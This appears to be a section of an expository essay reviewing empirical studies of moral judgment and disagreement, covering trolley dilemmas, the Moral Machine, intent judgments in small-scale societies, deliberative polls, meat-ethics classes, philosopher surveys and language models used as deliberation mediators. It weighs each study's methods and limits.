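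Rawat and Rust give an example with 10 situations and three options in each. Behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but by their count the person's values, beliefs and patience contain a total of 321 unknowns. Researchers usually close this gap by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate and that the value of one option in each situation is already known. If the second assumption is wrong, a model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make false predictions about new circumstances.

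The new circumstances are the ones that matter for convergence under reflection. If the woman learned that her neighbours would never help her again, she would carry on if she valued giving and stop if she valued only receiving. We cannot tell which from her present behaviour, but researchers can find out if they can observe her in a second setting, such as a city where nobody returns favours. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two settings are enough if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. The values are then known except for a constant added to all of them, which makes no difference to choices. In 2024, Yao and colleagues showed that observing people who plan different distances ahead can reveal both their values and how much they discount the future.

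The dictator game uses the same idea, since the recipient can't refuse a low offer and so the consequences of making one change. Researchers can also use what they know about a person's values to infer beliefs from behavior, or the other way around. In a 2025 study, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances. Someone studying moral values would instead measure beliefs and infer values.

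These proofs assume that people choose well, apart from random variation, so they do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. They also assume that a person's values stay the same from one setting to the next, which is doubtful for a villager who moves to a city and may come to care about different things.

Comparing groups requires a further assumption about their decision processes. Suppose people in two countries value returning a wallet 1 unit more than taking the money, but β is 2 in one country and 1 in the other, perhaps because clerks in the second are busier. The first group will return 88 per cent of wallets and the second 73 per cent. Researchers could not find out why the rates differ by using more wallets, because a larger β and a stronger preference for honesty have exactly the same effect on these choices. They could estimate β separately by having both groups choose between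 sums of money, but they would have to assume that the same sum is worth as much to people in both countries.

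## Experiments on the reasons behind moral judgments

In a controlled vignette experiment, researchers write two versions of a short story that differ in a single feature and compare how people judge them. They can rarely isolate a feature this way in a real village. Some researchers show each version to a randomly chosen half of the participants, while others ask everyone to judge both.

*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used this method to study harm that people cause by doing nothing. In its best-known story, a tennis player named John wants his opponent, Ivan, to fall ill before a match and knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Ivan chooses the dressing himself and John keeps quiet. John's aim and Ivan's illness are the same in both versions, but participants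 often judged such silence less immoral than the recommendation. Psychologists call this tendency omission bias, although not everyone thinks it is an error.

Controlled vignettes are useful for comparing countries because they cancel some translation errors. If a badly chosen word makes every rating in one country harsher by the same amount, the effect disappears when researchers subtract the rating of one version of the story from the rating of the other.

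If the two ratings differ, people's judgments respond to the feature that changed, but we still don't know why. Participants may think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, that John's silence did not cause the illness, or that a man who would recommend the dressing is more dangerous. Spranca and colleagues found that people who rated omissions as less bad also tended to say that omissions do not cause outcomes. The same people might have given a different reason if asked to explain their ratings.

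### Trolley dilemmas in more than 40 countries

In a trolley dilemma, a runaway railway wagon will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 people answered three versions of the dilemma on a website available in ten languages.

| Version | What the man in the story can do | Average share who would sacrifice one person |
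|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the wagon to a side track, where it will hit one person | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it to a side track that leads back to the five, where one person's body will stop it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge, so that their body slows the wagon | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop also seemed to be about the same size everywhere, since the differences between countries shrank as sample size increased. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied even among countries with large samples, so chance does not explain the variation.

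This is agreement about which sacrifices are easier to accept, not about which are acceptable. In a country where 51 per cent would push the large person, two people picked at random have about a 50 per cent chance of disagreeing, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a later study of the same question, points out that they had no direct evidence for this.

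Acceptance of such sacrifices was higher in countries with more relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries and were mostly due to differences among Asian countries. Earlier experiments, conducted only in Western societies, had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, so Awad and colleagues suggest that endorsing one is riskier where friends are hard to replace. People there may hide the view, which would be social desirability bias, or may come to find it unthinkable, and the data fit both explanations.

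The participants were volunteers. Among the 20,000 or so who described themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Young, educated internet users may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are.

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the one person's death is the means of saving the five, and the man who acts must cause it with his own muscles, which psychologists call personal force. In 2009, Joshua Greene and his colleagues published American experiments that varied these two features separately. Greene's book *Moral Tribes* (2013) gives the share of people who approved of each act.

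| | The death is the means of saving the five | The death is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes or knocks someone off the bridge | 31% | 81% |
| The agent uses a switch | 59% | 87% |

Personal force reduced approval by 28 percentage points when the death was a means and by only 6 points when it was a side effect. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another.

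*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Participants rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 9. Personal force made acts less acceptable to participants in all three clusters. The interaction between personal force and intention appeared in the Western cluster, but the evidence for it in the other two was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

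In the experiment on the interaction, 9,844 people judged a trolley dilemma, but the researchers excluded those who already knew such dilemmas, which left only 3,984. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so in a balanced experiment its margin of error is twice that of either feature's average effect. Estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people. The inconclusive results could therefore be due to small samples, a real cultural difference, or familiar participants having already thought about the problem.

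A University of Waikato press release, *Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022), gives the total number of participants as 27,502 and reports that the researchers observed no cultural variation, a stronger claim than their own conclusion about the interaction. Bago and colleagues also found no strong association between a country's individualism and its judgments. This is compatible with the finding about relational mobility, a different trait that predicted acceptance even after Awad and colleagues controlled for individualism.

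Small farming communities appear to differ on whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save others. PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021) describes a study of 109 Yali and 95 Canadians in which the Yali were less willing to kill one person to save five. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

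A refusal to sacrifice someone is also hard to interpret. The person may care little about the number of lives saved, care a great deal about the rule against killing, or dislike intervening in anything. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which separates these motives with four versions of each dilemma. The versions differ in whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action, and in whether the action does more good than harm.

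| What guides the person | Forbidden, more good | Forbidden, more harm | Required, more good | Required, more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Acts | Refrains | Acts | Refrains |
| Norms | Refrains | Refrains | Acts | Acts |
| Preference for inaction | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |

An ordinary trolley dilemma provides only the first column of answers, in which someone guided by norms and someone who prefers inaction respond the same way. Researchers have used the full design to compare American and Japanese participants. People in two countries could refuse at the same rate for quite different reasons.

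### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues collected their trolley data on the Moral Machine, a website mainly about self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The software randomly varied nine features, including the number of people on each side, their age, sex and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. In 2018, the team published results from about 40 million of these decisions, made in 233 countries and territories.

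With so many random features, researchers do not need pairs of stories that differ in only one. To estimate the effect of age, they take all the dilemmas with younger people on one side and older people on the other and calculate

Δ*P* = share of decisions that spare the younger − share that spare the older.

Because the software assigned the other features at random, the younger group was as likely as the older one to be in the car or crossing illegally. The effects of those features cancel out over many decisions. For age, Δ*P* was 0.49. The shares of decisions that spared the younger and older sides add up to 1, so people spared the younger side about 75 per cent of the time.

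An average like this doesn't show how much people disagree. Δ*P* would be 0.5 if everyone spared the younger side three times in four, but also if half the population always spared it and the other half ignored age. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by looking at several decisions from each person.

People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The team then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their nine averages and found the three clusters that Bago and colleagues later used. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one many Asian and Muslim countries, and the Southern one Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people had a weaker preference for humans over pets.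 But a clustering program will divide any set of countries into groups, even if they vary smoothly. The clusters also contain many neighbours and former colonies of the same power, so Galton's problem applies.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the Moral Machine website had forced people to discriminate. When they added the option of treating both sides equally, most people wanted cars to ignore age, sex and social status. Suppose that 90 per cent of people think a car should ignore age, but everyone would spare the young if they had to choose. A forced choice would then produce a Δ*P* (the probability of sparing the young minus that of sparing the old) of 1, the highest possible value, although only 10 per cent would favour the young if they could choose equal treatment.

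The forced choice measured an existing preference, since people with no leaning would have chosen at random and produced a Δ*P* of zero. But that preference may be only a tie-breaker, which is a weaker commitment than a view about whose life matters more. Countries in different clusters might agree that all lives count equally and differ mainly in their tie-breakers. However, some people may pick "treat them equally" without meaning it, because it is a respectable way to avoid a hard choice. Asking the question with and without an equal-treatment option would show how much the differences between clusters depend on the format.

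### Accidents and intentions in ten societies

Legal systems distinguish murder from manslaughter, and many psychologists had assumed that people everywhere judge accidents more leniently than deliberate harm. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, with 322 people from eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa.

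Each participant heard four stories about a man who stole, hit someone, poisoned a water supply or ate a forbidden food. The versions differed in whether he acted deliberately or by accident, or in whether he had a motive for the act or a reason not to do it. For example, he took someone's bag either on purpose or because he mistook it for his own. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

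Across all the societies, bad intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 5. If 30 per cent of people would call an accident at least "bad", about 68 per cent would say the same of the deliberate act. The odds were multiplied by 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for the forbidden food, and this last effect was not quite statistically significant.

Intent had the largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa and no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In the study's statistical model, intent would multiply the odds by about 3 in a society where its effect was one standard deviation below average, and by about 8 where it was one standard deviation above.

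Findings about a particular story in a particular society are less certain. Each society had about 32 participants, so only about 16 heard each version. If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between versions would be about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. The study found no effect for poisoning among the Himba, but it could have missed a moderate one.

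The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study on the blog Cognition and Culture, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. He noticed that Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act and suggested they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved strangers, and Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from distant outsiders, such as tourist resorts, than from villagers they know. Clark Barrett replied that some, much or all of the variation might come from people interpreting the stories differently.

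Another part of the study suggests that Yasawans did not use the middle of the scale for everything. The researchers varied a man's reason for hitting someone, and people in every society, including Yasawa, judged him much less harshly if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles also excused him if he wrongly believed he was breaking up a fight, but Yasawans did not. People in all the societies refused to excuse a man who sincerely believed that hitting weak people to toughen them up was praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues see this as a hint that some belief in objective morality may be universal, although a relativist who judges by local standards would condemn him too.

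In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intent. They propose that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. Americans, for example, excuse many accidents, but not a driver who speeds after misreading the limit. People who depend on scarce water may think that putting any substance in a well is reckless, so even an honest mistake seems blameworthy. They could share the American view of accidents and differ only on how careful a person should be.

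Part of their statistical case is weak. They note that differences in how each society judged each story accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in the weight of intent. But the larger figure measures how harshly people judged theft or poisoning, whatever the man intended. It is better to compare how much the effect of intent varied across stories with how much it varied across societies, and those two figures were almost equal.

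*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes fieldwork in Madagascar, where people think that incest brings catastrophe on a whole community even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people readily distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and on purpose, so asking them only about incest could wrongly suggest that they ignore intentions. Young and Saxe (2011) found a similar pattern among Americans, for whom innocent intent excused accidental harm more than it excused accidental incest.

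The wording of the question can also change how much intent appears to matter. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental states* that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, but give more weight to the outcome when deciding on blame and punishment. If one language's translation of "bad" is closer to "blameworthy", intent will seem to matter less there. Such differences in wording probably do not explain most of the variation that Barrett and colleagues found, because the ratings of badness, punishment and reputation in their study were closely correlated.

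Another experiment suggests that the Yasawan judgments depend partly on attention. Rita McNamara and her colleagues found that Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to cause harm. After a task that made them think about thoughts instead of actions, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. If such a small prompt can reverse a judgment, the original difference is poor evidence of radical disagreement. But the second judgment may not be the one Yasawans would reach on reflection, since the researchers chose what to draw their attention to.

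### Harm by omission in a Mayan community

*The remote rural community that thinks letting someone die is as bad as killing them* (Jarrett, 2010) describes how Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser presented translated moral dilemmas to a rural Mayan community in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico. Like people elsewhere, the villagers thought it worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. But they did not think harmful acts were worse than harmful omissions, or harm by direct contact worse than harm at a distance.

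The researchers tried several stories about omission, including one for children, and got the same result each time, so a translation error is unlikely. The Mayan villagers also agreed that someone who acts is more responsible for causing the harm than someone who fails to act. Spranca and colleagues had found that omission bias goes with the belief that omissions don't cause outcomes, but the villagers apparently recognised the causal difference and gave it no moral weight. A disagreement about causation is therefore a poor defusing explanation.

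A difference in circumstances is a better explanation. Mayans in a more urban community showed omission bias, and Abarbanell and Hauser suggest that the villagers' lives are so closely connected that everyone has strong duties to help. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron had found a similar effect, in which people who showed the bias when judging conduct between strangers did not show it when judging conduct between friends. The villagers may therefore have imagined neighbours where city dwellers imagined strangers. Researchers could test this by specifying the relationship in the story and checking whether the villagers excuse a stranger who does nothing.

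The villagers' indifference to direct contact seems to conflict with Bago and colleagues' finding that personal force matters in every cluster of countries. Differences between the samples are a more likely explanation than the distinction between personal force and contact. An effect can be present on average in a cluster of countries but absent from a village in one of them, and a study in 45 countries can easily include nobody who lives as these villagers do. Personal force does not require contact, since someone can push a man with a pole, but the Mayan stories contrasted pushing a person with using a trap, which changes both.

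The side-effect distinction appears in both the Mayan village and the large online studies, so the evidence that it is widespread is the strongest. The evidence on omission and intent suggests that people may apply similar principles to situations they understand differently, but none of these studies asked participants how they pictured the story.

### When people cannot explain their judgments

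In the best-known study of people's stated reasons, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told about 30 American students the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, for example by bringing up the contraception when a student mentioned birth defects. Many students ran out of reasons but did not change their minds.

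Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. In 2001 he argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, as a lawyer does for a client. Fitzpatrick relies on this evidence when he describes everyday moral judgments as fast and automatic.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that the students had good reasons. Many of the people they questioned did not believe the story's stipulation that the relationship would be harmless. Someone who thinks that the siblings took a serious risk has a reason to disapprove, even if no harm resulted. Others thought that incest was wrong in itself. After the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either kind of reason, hardly any dumbfounded people remained.

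Cillian McHugh and his colleagues argued in 2020 that this method excluded too many participants, because agreeing with a reason the researcher suggests does not show that the reason produced the judgment. They looked for people who also mentioned harm unprompted and applied the same reasoning to other risky acts. Few did both, and the researchers again found dumbfounding. Some people therefore seem unable to explain their judgments, but Royzman's objection still applies to the original interviews. A participant who rejects a stipulated fact is judging a different story from the one the researcher wrote, and an ordinary comprehension check will not catch this, because the participant understood the words.

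People can also give fluent reasons for views they never held. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated this in 2012 with a trick questionnaire on a clipboard, which asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies. When they turned the page, a strip of paper carrying two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. The participants' ratings did not change, so someone who had agreed that an act was permissible now appeared to have agreed that it was not.

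The researchers then asked the participants to explain some of their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Some people may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time, or gone along with it to avoid embarrassment. But they still argued for a position they had rejected minutes earlier, and a researcher who did not know about the trick would have recorded those arguments as their reasons.

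Studies that only ask people why they disagree can be misleading, because the reasons people give may not be the ones behind their judgments. Suppose that opponents of assisted dying in one country cite the danger of pressure from relatives, and supporters in another say that such pressure is rare. A researcher might conclude that the two groups share their values and differ only about the facts. But the opponents may have begun with a feeling that assisted dying is wrong and mentioned pressure because it is a familiar argument. Correcting their factual belief would then leave their judgment unchanged. Researchers can also make the opposite error when people cite a sacred principle but their opposition depends on what they expect to happen.

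A vignette can test the reason someone gives for a moral judgment. If Tom says he opposes assisted dying because relatives might pressure the patient, the researcher can ask him about a patient with no living relatives. If he changes his verdict, that is evidence that pressure matters to him. If he still says no, he may have another reason, or he may think a doctor could pressure the patient instead, so the researcher also needs to ask whether he accepts that nobody is pressuring the patient to die. If he accepts this and still opposes the request, pressure cannot be his whole reason, though he may be unable to say what else is.

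## Studies that give people information, argument and time to reflect

Most people who answer a vignette do so within a minute and never hear an objection. Some researchers instead give people briefing papers, opponents to argue with or a lesson in ethics, and measure their opinions before and after. Each is a modest idealisation procedure, so these studies come closest to testing whether living people's values converge under reflection. Sobel's complaint about Smith's historical argument also applies here, because people can come to agree for reasons other than having reasoned well, but experimenters, unlike historians, can design studies to address this problem.

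### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring those people together to discuss the issues, and then ask the same questions again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on one such poll, America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants received briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked for balance. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaire without taking part.

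Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of these. The gap between the parties' average ratings narrowed significantly on 20 of the 26, while the control group hardly changed.

| Proposal | Change among Democrats | Change among Republicans | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | −0.91 | −2.33 | 3.75 | 2.33 |
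| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | +0.51 | +1.47 | 4.10 | 3.14 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | −0.82 | −2.61 | 4.67 | 2.88 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | +0.13 | +0.82 | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | −0.14 | −0.53 | 4.59 | 4.98 |

Over the weekend, the share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democrats became even more opposed to reducing refugee numbers, so the parties converged only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. On the economy, however, participants moved to the right on average, and Democrats' support for the most ambitious redistributive proposals fell by about 40 percentage points.

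Fishkin and colleagues took several precautions against conformity. Nobody voted or had to announce a final opinion, participants filled in the questionnaires confidentially, and moderators did not push for consensus. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all, so the discussion seems essential. But the discussion could have narrowed the gaps either through the arguments or because participants came to like their opponents. Participants stayed in the same small group all weekend and ended up feeling much warmer towards the other party.

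The agreement did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. The average on the economy rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on opinions seemed to disappear, although participants still voted differently from the control group.

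Fishkin and his co-authors do not think this undermines the method, because they want to know what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. They expect people to forget some of the arguments and return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a reasonable defence of deliberative polls as advice to governments, but studying convergence under reflection also requires deciding which answers count as reflective. The answers participants gave in Dallas are better evidence if they later forgot good arguments, but the later answers are better if participants had gone along with pleasant company and reconsidered at home. Researchers could help address this by asking people in a follow-up survey to restate the best arguments from both sides before they answer.

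A Republican who learned how officials screen refugees might also have changed position without changing any basic value. That would still be evidence of convergence under reflection, because it would mean that a factual disagreement had divided people who shared a value.

### Agreement on the issue without agreement on the answer

Discussion can also help people agree on what they disagree about. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls in which people had ranked the options on a total of 13 issues.

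Suppose a town has to choose between coal, gas and wind power. Coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. If everyone sees the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, some will rank coal first and others wind, but nobody should rank gas last, because gas is always closer to what a person wants than one of the extremes is. Rankings that fit a common order of this kind are called single-peaked. List and colleagues found the order of options that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share of participants it fitted. They separately measured agreement on the answer as the chance that two randomly chosen people have the same first choice.

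The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical case, 70 per cent of rankings fit the common order before the discussion, and 60 per cent of people put coal first, 20 per cent gas and 20 per cent wind. Afterwards, 90 per cent of rankings fit, but 40 per cent of people put coal first, 20 per cent gas and 40 per cent wind. More people now share a view of what is at stake, but the chance that two randomly chosen people have the same first choice has fallen from 44 to 36 per cent.

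The polls produced a similar pattern. The share of rankings that fitted a common order rose by 10 percentage points on average, but agreement on the first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. The share fitting a common order rose by about 15 points among participants who scored higher on a factual test at the end, and by 5 points among the rest. This suggests that people were learning about the issue and not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

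Nadia and Tom could reach the same kind of agreement about assisted dying. After a long conversation, they might both accept that the question is how many people the law must help to make up for one person being pressured into dying, even if she still says five and he says fifty. A researcher who recorded only their votes would miss this agreement.

It is unclear how far this finding extends to moral disputes. Most of the 13 issues were about electricity supply in Texas or local government in Connecticut. On the three issues the public had already debated at length, including the future of the British monarchy, the share of fitting rankings did not rise overall. People have argued about abortion and euthanasia for decades, so a weekend of discussion may add little to their understanding of what divides them.

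### Teaching students about the ethics of eating meat

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested whether moral argument changes what people do as well as what they say. They divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One read a philosophical article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video with footage from factory farms. The other did the same with material on giving to charity.

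About a week later, 43 per cent of the group that had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the other group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted that purchases would not change, while his two co-authors had predicted that they would.

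The result does not show that the arguments changed the students' minds, because all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians and the students had no assigned reading on the other side. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*) therefore used teaching assistants with varied diets and showed the video to only half of the classes. The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, whether or not they had seen the video. Meat purchases fell again, perhaps more among those who had seen it, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students.

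It is uncertain how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Andrew Jalil and others, who taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the students' purchases and then slowly returned to its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

Even if the arguments caused the whole change, they made the students disagree more. When 29 per cent of a group hold a view, two randomly chosen members have a 41 per cent chance of disagreeing about it. At 43 per cent, the chance is 49 per cent. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they expected opinion to move in one direction. If further study kept moving students that way, they would disagree more at first and less later. If it persuaded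 only the half who were already open to the idea, the disagreement would remain. The effect of one class doesn't show which would happen.

### What philosophers think after years of reflection

Professional philosophers have studied philosophy for much longer than a single class. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 of them on 100 philosophical questions. When asked what makes acts right, about 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32 per cent towards deontology, which emphasises duties; and 31 per cent towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one.

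Philosophers agreed more about particular cases than about theories. About 82 per cent thought abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. In the Footbridge dilemma, 56 per cent would not push the large person and 22 per cent would. But about half saw nothing wrong with eating animals in ordinary circumstances, despite the near-consensus against it among those who write about factory farming. Studying the subject may change people's minds, or philosophers who already object to eating meat may be more likely to write about factory farming.

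Brian Leiter regards lasting disputes among philosophers as especially important evidence against convergence. Philosophers know the relevant arguments, have practiced reasoning for years and have heard the best objections to their views. If ignorance and haste caused most moral disagreement, we would expect much less of it among them.

Parfit replies that secular ethics is still young, like the sciences before religious authorities loosened their hold on them. If he is right, philosophers' disputes are weak evidence of where the inquiry will end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that philosophers describe the method of reflection so vaguely that it is hard to tell whether anyone has reflected competently. But Parfit's reply could excuse any amount of disagreement, so its defenders would have to say what progress should look like along the way, such as a steady narrowing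 of the range of views that specialists take seriously.

Research by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gives some support to both readings. In 2012 they reported that the order in which people saw moral dilemmas affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as those of other academics and the general public. The order also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case before answering. Neither this nor expertise on the specific issue reduced the effect.

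If order affects philosophers this much, some of their disagreements may depend on which examples they happened to see first, and so not be radical. But the same result suggests that careful reflection doesn't remove the influence of order, so two people who start with the same views might end up with different ones, as Hubin and the random-walk picture suggest. Order effects in a single questionnaire are also too limited to explain why philosophers have divided into the same few schools for centuries.

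Philosophers are poor experimental subjects in other ways. Nobody assigned them to philosophy at random or recorded what they believed beforehand. The profession rewards people for defending new positions, which may sustain disagreement, and surveys ask about disputed questions and leave out those that almost everyone agrees on, such as whether it is wrong to torture children for fun. On the other hand, most of the philosophers surveyed work in English-speaking or other Western countries, so their agreement on abortion may reflect the society around them. A better study would survey new graduate students and follow them for twenty years, including those who leave philosophy.

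It is also uncertain whether their reflection affects their conduct. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures. For example, ethicists were more likely to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating about as much of it. Sneddon (2020) concluded that researchers had found no evidence that the reflection involved in ethics education affects behaviour. The receipts from Riverside are now some evidence that such reflection can affect behaviour, at least for a few weeks.

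### Deliberation with the help of language models

Small-group discussion is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models as mediators and interviewers. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The model drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and presented the likely winner. Members criticised that statement, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

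Endorsing a statement is a weak form of agreement, because a mediator can win support with wording that each side interprets differently. Researchers could check for this by asking members to apply the statement to a few specific cases. If members agree about the statement but still divide over the cases as they did before, the agreement is thin in Sobel's sense.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to identify the values behind people's opinions. They recruited 500 Americans, who each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. The procedure had three steps.

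1. A language model interviewed each participant about what a good answer should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the model asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the value on a card, which the participant could edit.
2. The model wrote short stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser.
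3. Where a majority agreed that someone had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

The arrows were nearly consistent, with only one small loop, and 89 per cent of participants thought the final graph was fair. The researchers think the method lets wiser values emerge without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. For example, a value contributed by a woman who had considered having an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part.

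However, some of the agreement comes from the method itself. The researchers told the model to write stories that made each change seem like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's bias could influence the votes. They also left out conflicts that participants could not resolve, which they say were rare. Researchers could check for this influence by having the model write an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If most people approved of both changes, they would be responding to the storytelling. Also, people who agree on how to advise a frightened girl considering an abortion may still disagree about whether abortion is wrong.

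Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Tessler, develop this work further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They want models of value that distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. Convergence researchers need this distinction, but the paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical.

There is now some evidence that a language model can shift people's values even when it has not been instructed to. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text the researchers had compiled from the same models' output. The researchers had instructed the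 models to help people think without recommending anything.

People who had the conversations gave their own interests more weight relative to those of others than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference was similar for all three models and had disappeared by the third dilemma. People surveyed straight after such a conversation could therefore report a value that they would no longer report half an hour later.

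The same experiment shows that a researcher could easily mistake another change for convergence. By the third dilemma, the differences between the value profiles of people who had talked to a model had shrunk by 27 per cent relative to the readers. This was mainly because their profiles had become more similar in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people had moved towards a common ranking of values.

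### Telling reasons from conformity, persuasion and fatigue

People who agree after a discussion may have found the same arguments convincing. They may also have wanted to fit in (conformity), trusted a skilled speaker or one-sided text (persuasion), or become too tired to keep defending their views (fatigue). Persuasion can involve good reasons, so the important question is whether an equally skilled case for the opposite conclusion would have convinced people just as well.

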